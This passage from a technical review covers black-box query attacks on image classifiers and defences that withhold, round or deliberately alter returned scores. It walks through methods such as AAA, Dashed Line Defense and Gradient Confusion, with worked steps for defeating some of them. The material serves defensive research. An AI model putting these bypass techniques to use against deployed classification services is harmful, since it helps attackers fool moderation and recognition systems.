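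With 1,000 queries, the winning attacks came much closer to white-box attacks than the organisers' baselines, which included a shortened Boundary Attack. The organisers nevertheless wrote that ensemble adversarial training can effectively defend against transfer attacks, a claim that was out of date by 2020. The contest did not directly test this claim, because the three leading defences all relied on multi-step adversarial training.

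The second-placed defence borrowed from the ensemble method. Xuefei Ning, Wenshuo Li and Yu Wang trained their network on multi-step examples made on itself and on stored examples made on three other networks. The stored examples helped only when the attack that produced them stopped as soon as it had fooled an adversarially trained network, so that each picture was changed just enough to be useful. The team tried many versions without this early stop, and none helped.

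The rules favoured the attackers by requiring each classifier to give the same answer to the same picture every time and forbidding it to remember earlier queries. A real service may vary its answers and watch for runs of similar pictures.

### Returning only the top scores

A service can also return scores for only the few most likely classes. An attacker who wants a picture of skiers labelled "dog" then cannot see the score for "dog", because it is not in the list. The NES paper's attack starts with a photograph of a dog, as its label-only attack does, and makes it more like the picture of skiers while keeping "dog" in the list. The attacker can read the real score throughout, so this attack doesn't need noisy copies.

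The paper reports results for three versions of its attack on the same Inception v3, with the same budget of 0.05 and randomly chosen target labels. The last two columns of the table convert the median number of queries into money and time, using Clarifai's 2018 price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries and Google's 2019 limit of 1,800 requests per minute.

| Returned by the classifier | Success rate | Median queries | Cost | Time |
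|---|---|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 | 6 minutes |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 | 28 minutes |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 | 25 hours |

Hiding all but the top score multiplied the number of queries needed by about 4, and hiding that score as well multiplied it by another 54. A good part of the first increase may come from the attack's slow schedule. The attack starts with a permitted change of 0.5 and lowers it by 0.001 at a time, so it needs at least 450 rounds to reach 0.05. At 50 queries per round, that is at least 22,500 queries.

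Later work shows that the second increase was also specific to the methods of 2018. Suya and colleagues adapted the Square Attack to a service that returns only the top label and its score. The adapted attack clearly beat the NES version as the number of queries grew, up to a limit of 100,000. But SignFlip, which uses only the label, mostly beat both. The order may differ at low query counts, since the adapted Square Attack appears to have succeeded more than 30% of the time at 10,000 queries, compared with 20% for the best label-only attack.

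An attacker who receives a score can ignore it, so the best possible attack on a service that returns the top score needs no more queries than the best possible attack on one that returns only labels. When a test finds otherwise, as this one mostly did, researchers have not yet learned to use the extra score. Operators should not rely on that gap in known attacks for protection.

Attacks with access to the full list of scores still do far better, so withholding the other classes' scores makes it harder to force a chosen label. This achieves nothing for a classifier with only two classes, because the probabilities sum to 1 and a top probability of 0.9 means the other is 0.1.

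The NES paper also tested the method on a commercial service, Google Cloud Vision. The service returned a list of varying length, from an unknown set of labels, with confidence scores that were neither probabilities nor logits. The attack altered a photograph of skiers so that its top label was "dog", at 91%, although the picture still looked like skiers. The service still listed "snow" lower down, at 84%. The permitted change was 0.1, or about 25 brightness steps, twice the budget in the ImageNet tests. The paper presents only this picture and gives no success rate for the service, so it doesn't show how reliable the attack was.

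Brendel and colleagues attacked two Clarifai models, which recognised brands and celebrities. Clarifai returned confidence scores, but the researchers gave the Boundary Attack only the predicted names. These models were harder to fool than ImageNet networks. Most of the successful attacks changed pixels by a typical amount of about 8 to 25 brightness steps, which left slightly visible noise in some pictures.

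### Rounding the scores

Rounding keeps the scores but removes the small differences between them. If an attacker changes one brightness value by one step and the top probability falls from 0.9731 to 0.9728, a service that rounds to two decimals returns 0.97 both times, so the attacker cannot see the drop. The returned score changes only when the true probability falls below 0.965. If the probability keeps falling at the same rate, that takes a change about 27 times as large.

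How much rounding hides depends on how confident the classifier is. With two classes, each returned probability covers the following range of margins.

| Returned probability | True margin in logits | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 5.29 or more | Unlimited |
| 0.99 | 4.18 to 5.29 | 1.11 |
| 0.97 | 3.32 to 3.66 | 0.35 |
| 0.80 | 1.36 to 1.42 | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | −0.02 to 0.02 | 0.04 |

An attacker who starts from a confidently classified photograph may see only a rounded score of 1.00 for a long time, which is no more useful than a label. The scores become more informative as the image approaches the decision boundary, where rounding hides very little. The attacker can therefore start near the boundary, as label-only attacks do, and use the rounded scores from there.

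Rounding should most hinder attacks that take tiny steps, such as those that estimate a slope one brightness value at a time. SignHunter and the Square Attack take much longer steps, so the score differences they rely on are usually larger. The NES paper recovered a usable score from labels, which are the extreme case of rounding, by averaging over noisy copies of the image. The same averaging should recover some of the digits that milder rounding removes, provided the noise is large enough to push some copies over a rounding threshold.

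Defensive distillation, a training method from 2016, had an effect similar to extreme rounding. It trains a second network on the outputs of a first one, with the logits of both divided by a constant. After training, the operator leaves out the division, which makes the logits much larger and the probabilities almost exactly 0 or 1. The success rate of white-box attacks that relied on those probabilities fell from nearly 100% to 0.5%, because the gradient had almost vanished. When attackers used the logits instead, the success rate returned to almost 100%. Distillation had hardly moved the decision boundary, so the Boundary Attack still succeeded when Brendel and colleagues gave it only the labels. The changes it needed were about 1.1 times as large as on an ordinary network for MNIST and 1.5 times as large for CIFAR-10.

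### What honest users lose

Many users need the confidence as well as the label. One of Clarifai's services returned the probability that a picture was unsuitable for work. A website could block pictures above 0.95, send those between 0.3 and 0.95 to a moderator, and publish the rest. With labels only, the site must accept a single threshold chosen by the service, and its moderators cannot tell which pictures are doubtful. Users who rank pictures by confidence or combine several classifiers also need the confidence.

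Fewer or coarser scores inconvenience these users less. Two decimals are enough to apply a threshold of 0.95, and a site with thousands of possible labels rarely needs the scores of the unlikely ones. However, the measures that inconvenience honest users least also leave attackers with the most information.

Commercial image services generally return scores for only some labels. Suya and colleagues reported in 2023 that Google Cloud Vision returned scores for only the few most likely of its tens of thousands of labels, while Clarifai returned scores for at most 200 classes. They thought deployed classifiers were most likely to work this way, partly because it reduces the amount of data sent. Some consumer products show only labels, as Google Photos did with users' pictures in 2018.

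None of these choices affects an ordinary transfer attack. An operator who withholds useful scores therefore gains protection only against attackers who lack good local models, or whose local models fail on the pictures they care about.

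## 2021 to 2026: returning altered scores with the same label

Withholding or rounding scores takes information away from every user. A service can instead return a score for every class but change the values, ideally without changing the predicted class. Some methods add random noise so that the attacker cannot tell whether a small change to the picture helped. Others use a fixed rule that makes a helpful change look harmful. Both deliberately create something like the gradient masking that single-step training produced by accident.

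### Random noise

Random Noise Defense (RND), from 2021, adds a little noise to each picture before the network classifies it, so the same picture gets slightly different scores each time. The noise usually has a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.02 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Boundary defense, from 2022, adds noise to the logits instead, and a 2024 method adds it to values inside the network. *Random Logit Scaling* multiplies all the logits by the same random positive number, m, and draws a new m for each query.

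Only random scaling always preserves the label, because multiplying all the scores by the same positive number keeps the classes in the same order. The other methods can give a different class the highest score. If "cat" leads "dog" by 1.0 in logits and the service adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each, "dog" comes out ahead about 24% of the time. If "cat" leads by 5, this happens about twice in 10,000 queries, so the label changes mostly on pictures the network was unsure about.

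Scaling can still make a helpful change look harmful. In the first example, the attacker's first change to the cat photograph lowered the margin from 1.0 to 0.6. If the service draws m = 0.5 for the original and m = 2 for the changed version, it returns margins of 0.5 and 1.2, and the attacker discards the change.

*Random Logit Scaling* compares these methods on an ordinary ResNet-50, using 1,000 ImageNet images. The attacks have a perturbation budget of 0.05 (about 13 brightness steps) and a limit of 10,000 queries.

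| Random alteration | Loss of clean accuracy (points) | Square Attack success | SignHunter success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 100% |
| Noise on the input (0.02) | 2.1 | 75.5% | 52.2% |
| Noise on the logits | 2.2 | 87.8% | 76.5% |
| Noise inside the network | 0.2 | 77.5% | 58.0% |
| Scale between 0.5 and 10 | 0 | 59.6% | 24.5% |
| Scale between 0.5 and 1,000 | 0 | 48.5% | 21.4% |

With the widest range of scales, the Square Attack needed only 14 queries on average when it succeeded. It made the classifier mislabel nearly half of the pictures almost immediately, then made hardly any further progress. Its opening stripes and large squares cause some of these errors without guidance from the scores, so altering the scores cannot prevent them.

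The widest range also gives honest users little more than a label. When m ranges from 0.5 to 1,000, it exceeds 10 about 99% of the time. With two classes, an m above 10 turns even a 0.5 lead in logits into a probability above 0.99. On a CIFAR-10 network, the calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) rose from 2.7% to 4.5%. That network misclassifies 4.5% of pictures, so its calibration error would be the same if it reported 100% confidence every time.

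### How many queries it takes to average out the noise

An attacker can submit the same picture repeatedly and average the scores. Suppose each returned score carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the attacker wants to know which of two pictures has the lower score when the true difference is 0.001. The difference between two noisy scores has a standard deviation of 0.02·√2, or about 0.028. Averaging over n pairs of queries divides this by √n, so separating the pictures by two standard errors requires

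2 · 0.028/√n = 0.001

which gives n ≈ 3,200 pairs, or 6,400 queries. The number falls with the square of the difference. If the attacker takes a longer step that changes the score by 0.02, eight pairs are enough.

The figure of 3,200 also overstates the protection, because the attacker doesn't have to be sure of every comparison. Suppose the attacker tries a small step and its opposite, whose scores differ by 0.001, and moves to whichever looks better after one query each. This choice is right 51.4% of the time, and the average gain is about 0.000014. If the attacker uses 3,200 pairs of queries on 3,200 different directions, and their effects add up, the total gain is about 0.045, compared with less than 0.0005 from using them all on one direction.

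Standard search attacks do badly against noise partly because many of them store the lowest margin seen so far and compare each new candidate with it. With the same noise, whichever of 100 equally good candidates gets the most favourable noise typically looks about 0.05 better than it is. To replace it, a new candidate must actually be better by about that much or get similarly favourable noise. Querying the current picture again for each comparison removes this obstacle but doubles the number of queries.

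*Random Logit Scaling* tested averaging by running the Square Attack for 1,000 steps on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, with one or ten queries per candidate. The figures are success rates.

| Random alteration | One query | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on the input (0.01) | 56.8% | 82.7% |
| Noise on the input (0.02) | 57.0% | 74.2% |
| Noise on the logits | 56.5% | 69.9% |
| Noise inside the network | 58.9% | 71.6% |
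| Scale between 0.5 and 10 | 40.5% | 55.5% |
| Scale between 0.5 and 1,000 | 36.3% | 42.5% |

Random scaling resisted averaging best, but averaging is a poor way to attack it. The scale m multiplies every logit equally, so it cancels when the attacker divides one difference between logits by another. For the cat photograph, with logits 4, 3 and 0, the lead over "dog" divided by the lead over "fox" is 1/4, or 0.25, whatever m is. For the changed version, with logits 3.8, 3.2 and 0, it is 0.6/3.8, or about 0.16. The ratio reaches zero exactly when the true margin does, and the attacker can calculate it from a single response. If the service returns probabilities, the differences between their logarithms give the same ratio, unless some probabilities have been rounded to zero. *Random Logit Scaling* assumes that the service returns the scaled logits, so the ratio is available for every m. The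 paper's main tests do not include this attack.

### AAA: making progress look like failure

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, replaced noise with a fixed rule. Their defence, AAA, needs the logits but not the weights, and always gives the same answer to the same picture. It divides the possible margins into intervals of length τ and reverses the direction of change inside each one. For a true margin L, the linear version aims to return

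2·floor(L/τ)·τ + τ − L

where "floor" rounds down to a whole number. With τ = 4, an attacker who lowers the margin step by step sees the following.

| True margin | Returned margin |
|---|---|
| 9.5 | 10.5 |
| 9.0 | 11.0 |
| 8.1 | 11.9 |
| 7.9 | 4.1 |

Lowering the true margin from 9.5 to 9 brings the attacker closer to success, but the returned margin rises from 10.5 to 11, so a standard attack discards the change. The attack would keep a single step from 9.5 to 7.9, because that step crosses into the next interval and the returned margin falls to 4.1. AAA therefore works best when the attacker's steps change the margin by much less than τ, which Chen and colleagues set to 6.

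Their program also tries to make the confidence more accurate. It calculates a calibrated confidence by dividing the logits by a constant tuned on separate pictures, then adjusts the logits in 100 small steps to bring them close to both that confidence and the false margin. On a small CIFAR-10 picture, this added about 0.15 milliseconds to a prediction that took 1.02 milliseconds. The calibration error fell from 3.5% to 2.5%, so honest users got more accurate confidence scores on average.

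Chen and colleagues ran the Square Attack with up to 2,500 queries, using budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Defence | CIFAR-10: clean / 100 queries / 2,500 queries | ImageNet: clean / 100 queries / 2,500 queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% / 39.4% / 0.1% | 77.1% / 52.3% / 9.3% |
| RND | 91.1% / 60.8% / 49.2% | 75.3% / 58.7% / 50.5% |
| Adversarial training | 87.0% / 78.3% / 67.4% | 66.3% / 59.2% / 51.1% |
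| AAA-linear | 94.8% / 81.4% / 80.6% | 77.2% / 63.1% / 62.5% |

AAA had the highest accuracy under attack without losing clean accuracy. The extra 2,400 queries gained the attacker less than one percentage point, so the search had stalled.

These results assume that the attacker does not know about AAA. An attacker who knows about it can keep the candidates that raise the returned margin. This strategy reduced AAA-linear's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.4% to 57.3% within 100 queries. Chen and colleagues argued that working out the defence would take a real attacker many queries and much manual effort, but an attacker who has read about the method can skip that work. They also proposed a second version meant to withstand such an attack.

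AAA-sine replaces the sudden drops with a smooth wave:

L − ατ·sin(π(2r/τ − 1))

Here r is how far L lies above the bottom of its interval, and α sets the height of the wave. With τ = 6 and α = 0.7, the returned margin falls from 6 to about 0.2 as the true margin falls from 6 to 4.3. The returned margin then rises to about 5.8 as the true margin falls to 1.7, and finally both drop to zero. An attacker who always lowers the returned margin gets stuck near a true margin of 4.3, and one who always raises it gets stuck at a different point. AAA-sine kept 78.3% accuracy against the ordinary Square Attack and 76.4% against the reversed one, again with 100 queries.

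### Alternating between lowering and raising the margin

In 2026, two teams published nearly the same attack on AAA-sine. The attacker lowers the returned margin until several candidates in a row fail, then raises it until progress stops again, and keeps alternating. In the example above, the first switch can take the true margin from 4.3 to 1.7, and the second can take it to zero. But moving from 4.3 back towards 6 also raises the returned margin, so some switches waste queries.

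Fu and colleagues tested this on RegNet-Y, an ordinary ImageNet classifier, with 1,000 pictures it had labelled correctly, a budget of 0.05 and up to 2,500 queries. The classifier's accuracy with AAA-sine fell from 61.7% under the ordinary attack to 41.5%. *Random Logit Scaling* calls its version the Pendulum attack. It reports that the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 45.8% to 81.4% when the attacker switched after ten failures in a row and could make 10,000 queries.

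The successful Pendulum attacks took 2,946 queries on average, compared with 115 for the ordinary attack. The 100-query test in the original paper was therefore far too short to expose the weakness. AAA-sine mainly slows an adaptive attacker down, and how much that helps depends on the query limit.

### Dashed Line Defense

Fu and colleagues designed Dashed Line Defense, which appeared in February 2026, to mislead attackers whichever way they move. It needs only the model's scores, and it changes only the top class's score to bring the margin to the desired value.

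The defence divides the margins into intervals of length τ, as AAA does, and then cuts each interval into narrow stripes that alternate between two lines. If b is the bottom of the interval and r is the distance of the true margin above it, the defence returns

upper line: b + hτ + (1 − h)·r

lower line: b + hτ − h·r

When the true margin falls, the returned margin falls on the upper line but rises on the lower line. In the main tests, τ was 6, h was 0.3 and each stripe was 0.12 wide. An ordinary attack that tries the following candidates in turn gets trapped.

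| True margin | Line | Returned margin | Attacker's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | Upper | 9.20 | Start |
| 7.9 | Lower | 7.23 | Keep |
| 7.7 | Upper | 8.99 | Discard |
| 7.6 | Lower | 7.32 | Discard |
| 5.9 | Lower | 0.03 | Keep |

Once the attacker has kept a picture on the lower line, every better picture in the same interval looks worse, and only a jump into the next interval, below 6, looks like an improvement. Trying to raise the returned margin instead does not help, because the attacker then gets trapped on the upper line, where a higher returned margin means a higher true one.

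Fu and colleagues proved a bound for a version that picks the upper line at random with probability p. If the true margin starts at τ or more and no step changes it by as much as s, an ordinary search succeeds with probability at most

p^floor((τ − s)/s)

even with unlimited queries. With p = ½ and τ = 6, this is 1 in 2,048 for s = 0.5 but 1 in 4 for s = 2. The ordinary Square Attack fooled RegNet-Y on 23% of pictures despite the random version, so many pictures must have had smaller starting margins or larger steps than the more reassuring figure assumes.

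#### Four versions of the Square Attack

The team tested the fixed stripes against four versions of the attack: the ordinary version; one that switches direction after 23 failures; one that accepts a worse-looking candidate half the time; and simulated annealing, which accepts worse-looking candidates often at first and less often later. The table shows RegNet-Y's accuracy under each, with the same pictures and limits as before.

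| Version of the attack | No defence | RND (0.02) | AAA-sine | AAA-linear | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.1% | 53.8% | 61.7% | 79.9% | 76.4% |
| Switching direction | 6.9% | 58.2% | 41.5% | 17.5% | 77.7% |
| Accepting half of the worse-looking candidates | 32.4% | 56.3% | 62.1% | 76.7% | 69.4% |
| Simulated annealing | 61.5% | 58.4% | 62.6% | 68.5% | 66.3% |

Dashed Line Defense had the best worst-case result, at 66.3%, as it did on the other two networks, a WideResNet-50 (60.9%) and a vision transformer, MaxViT-T (81.4%). The comparison makes RND look stronger than it is, since none of the four attacks averages repeated queries.

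Simulated annealing was the most effective attack on Dashed Line Defense, but even the undefended RegNet-Y kept 61.5% accuracy against it. The defence raised this to 66.3% and added about three percentage points on the other two networks. The attack hardly uses the scores at first. At its starting setting, it accepts a candidate that looks 5 logits worse 82% of the time. The 66.3% is therefore close to what an attacker gets by placing squares almost at random. The defence made the scores nearly useless to these four attacks, but the result is weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who can work out the true margin.

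#### Recovering the true margin

Fu and colleagues advise against deploying the random version, because an attacker could resubmit a picture until both possible answers appear. They estimate that this takes five queries on average when p = ½, but the correct figure is three. Fixed stripes give only one answer per picture, and they argue that the attacker then cannot tell which line the answer came from.

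Judging by the formulas, an attacker who knows τ and h can undo the defence with simple arithmetic, using one query per picture and without knowing where the stripes are. Within an interval, the lower line never rises above b + hτ and the upper line never falls below it, so the attacker can tell from the returned margin which line was used. With τ = 6 and h = 0.3, the dividing value in the second interval is 7.8. A returned margin of 7.23 is below it, so the true margin is 6 + (7.8 − 7.23)/0.3 = 7.9. A returned margin of 8.99 is above it, so the true margin is 6 + (8.99 − 7.8)/0.7 = 7.7.

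An operator could keep τ and h secret, but an attacker could probably measure them. If the attacker gradually blends a photograph of one class into a photograph of another, the true margin is zero where the label changes, and the returned margin there is hτ, or 1.8. Further along the blend, the returned margin jumps each time the true margin crosses a multiple of τ. The attacker could do this once and use the result for every picture. None of the paper's four attacks is designed to recover the true margin, so this weakness follows from the formulas, not from an experiment. Rounding the scores would make the recovery less exact.

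Honest users also get some very misleading scores. Two pictures with true margins of 5.9 and 5.8 come back with margins of 0.03 and 5.86. With two classes, they should both get a probability of about 0.997, but the service returns 0.51 for the first and 0.997 for the second. A website that sends doubtful pictures to a moderator would send only the first. A smaller τ reduces the distortion but weakens the defence, especially against larger perturbations. The paper does not report calibration error.

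### Gradient Confusion

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, October 2026) uses the network's weights to choose scores that should steer the attacker towards the wrong pixels. AAA and Dashed Line Defense adjust the margin without using information about which pixels affect it. A company that rents a classifier and receives only its outputs could not use Gradient Confusion, because it would not have the weights.

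For each query, the defence goes through four steps:

1. It computes J, which records how fast each logit changes with each brightness value, and v, which records how fast the true margin in probabilities changes with each logit.
2. It computes −JᵀJ·v, the pattern of slopes that should point the attacker's estimated gradient away from the true one.
3. It searches for probabilities that would produce slopes close to this pattern, while limiting the total change to the probabilities to 0.5.
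4. It rescales the result to add up to one and, if another class has come out on top, restores the original label.

To save time on ImageNet, it adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities in the third step.

The derivation assumes without justification that, because the altered scores are close to the true ones, both respond to pixel changes in nearly the same way. This need not hold. In the rippled margin, a ripple of 0.02 barely changed the values but reversed the slope. The defence also solves a new problem for each picture, so the slope between its answers for two neighbouring pictures may not be the intended one. The case for Gradient Confusion therefore depends on its experiments.

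In one of these, the team followed ten CIFAR-10 pictures through 100 steps of the Square Attack and measured the angle between the true gradient and the one implied by the altered scores. The angle averaged 25 to 28 degrees for Gradient Confusion and settled at about 8 to 10 degrees for AAA-sine. For very small steps in random directions, the share of the attacker's decisions that are wrong equals the angle divided by 180 degrees, so an angle of 27 degrees makes only 15% of them wrong. That seems too little to explain how well the defence did, so the altered scores probably disrupt the Square Attack's larger steps in some other way.

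The main tests allowed 1,000 queries per picture and a budget of about 0.05. On CIFAR-10, with an ordinary ResNet-18, the attacks had the following success rates.

| Defence | Square Attack | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| RND (0.01) | 80.5% | 66.5% |
| Random scale between 0.5 and 10 | 47.3% | 21.1% |
| AAA-sine | 43.4% | 32.1% |
| Gradient Confusion | 30.7% | 14.5% |

Gradient Confusion's advantage was less consistent on ImageNet. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the Square Attack succeeded 33.8% of the time against Gradient Confusion and 26.7% against AAA-sine. SignHunter was also more effective against Gradient Confusion than against AAA-sine.

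Javeri and colleagues then ran two adaptive attacks on ViT-B/16, one that averages ten outputs per picture and one that switches direction after ten failures.

| Defence | Averaging | Switching direction |
|---|---|---|
| AAA-sine | 21.9% | 40.5% |
| Random scale | 36.2% | 23.6% |
| Gradient Confusion | 24.0% | 30.1% |

They conclude that Gradient Confusion has the lowest worst-case attack success rate, at 30.1%. But the ordinary Square Attack had succeeded 33.8% of the time, so neither adaptive attack improved on it, assuming that the tests used the same budget. Averaging could not have helped, because the defence gives the same answer each time a query is repeated, so nine of every ten queries are wasted. The switching attack was designed for the waves of AAA-sine. An attack designed for Gradient Confusion might, for example, compare pictures that are further apart, where true differences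 in the scores are more likely to outweigh the alteration.

Gradient Confusion also changes the scores more than its rivals do. Over 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the changes to each picture's probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.28 for AAA-sine and 0.11 for RND, out of a maximum of 2. The 0.58 is above the defence's own limit of 0.5, presumably because the defence rescales the probabilities and repairs labels after the search. The paper reports about 15% extra computing time, which is surprisingly low because one gradient computation usually takes at least as long as the prediction.

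The results for Dashed Line Defense and Gradient Confusion come from the teams that built them, and neither paper tests the other's defence. Gradient Confusion is also so new that outside researchers have had little time to attack it.

### Attackers who ignore the scores

A fixed rule that preserves every label also preserves the boundary between classes, so a label-only attacker gets the same answers as before and transferred examples succeed just as often. Fu and colleagues say their defence neither helps nor harms against label-only attacks, and random scaling has the same limitation. Random noise on the input blurs the boundary, so label-only attackers may have to repeat queries near it, but the noise also causes the errors on clean pictures.

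Chen and colleagues considered label-only attacks too inefficient to matter in practice. Their figures support this only for small perturbations. They ran RamBo, a label-only attack, with 2,500 queries on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, and limited the overall size of each perturbation.

| Limit on overall size | Accuracy under RamBo, no defence | Accuracy under the Square Attack, with AAA |
|---|---|---|
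| 1.5 | 94.1% | 82.4% |
| 2.0 | 69.5% | 73.0% |
| 2.5 | 10.4% | 63.5% |

AAA hardly changes any labels, so RamBo should do about as well with AAA as without it. At the largest limit, equivalent in size to changing every value by 11 or 12 brightness steps, an attacker who ignored the false scores would reduce accuracy to about 10%. The 63.5% measured with the Square Attack applies only to attackers who keep trusting the scores.

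### Altered scores on an adversarially trained network

An operator can also alter the scores of an adversarially trained network. Chen and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, using AAA-linear against the Square Attack with 2,500 queries.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Budget of 8/255 | Overall size of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA-linear | 94.8% | 80.6% | 63.5% |
| Adversarial training | 87.0% | 67.4% | 25.2% |
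| Both | 87.0% | 80.1% | 73.7% |

At the usual budget, the combination was no more accurate under attack than AAA alone, and it lost almost eight points of clean accuracy. However, among pictures that each network had classified correctly, the attack succeeded on about 8% with both defences and 15% with AAA alone. At the larger limit, the combination was also clearly more accurate under attack.

The pattern on ImageNet was similar. Adding AAA to an adversarially trained WideResNet-50 raised its accuracy after 2,500 queries from 51.1% to 59.7%, but an ordinary network with AAA was still more accurate, at 62.5%. With both defences, the attack succeeded on about 10% of correctly classified pictures, compared with 19% with AAA alone. AAA also reduced the adversarially trained network's calibration error from 5.0% to 2.6%.

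These tests don't cover the better reason for combining the defences, because the attacker did not know about AAA. If an attacker finds a way around the altered scores on CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network should still keep about 67% accuracy under the Square Attack, compared with 0.1% for the ordinary one. Adversarial training also moves the boundary between classes, so it can help against label-only and transfer attacks.

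Chen and colleagues did not combine AAA with ensemble adversarial training. That combination would probably give the operator much less protection if AAA failed, since SignHunter fooled ens4 on most pictures when the network returned its true scores.
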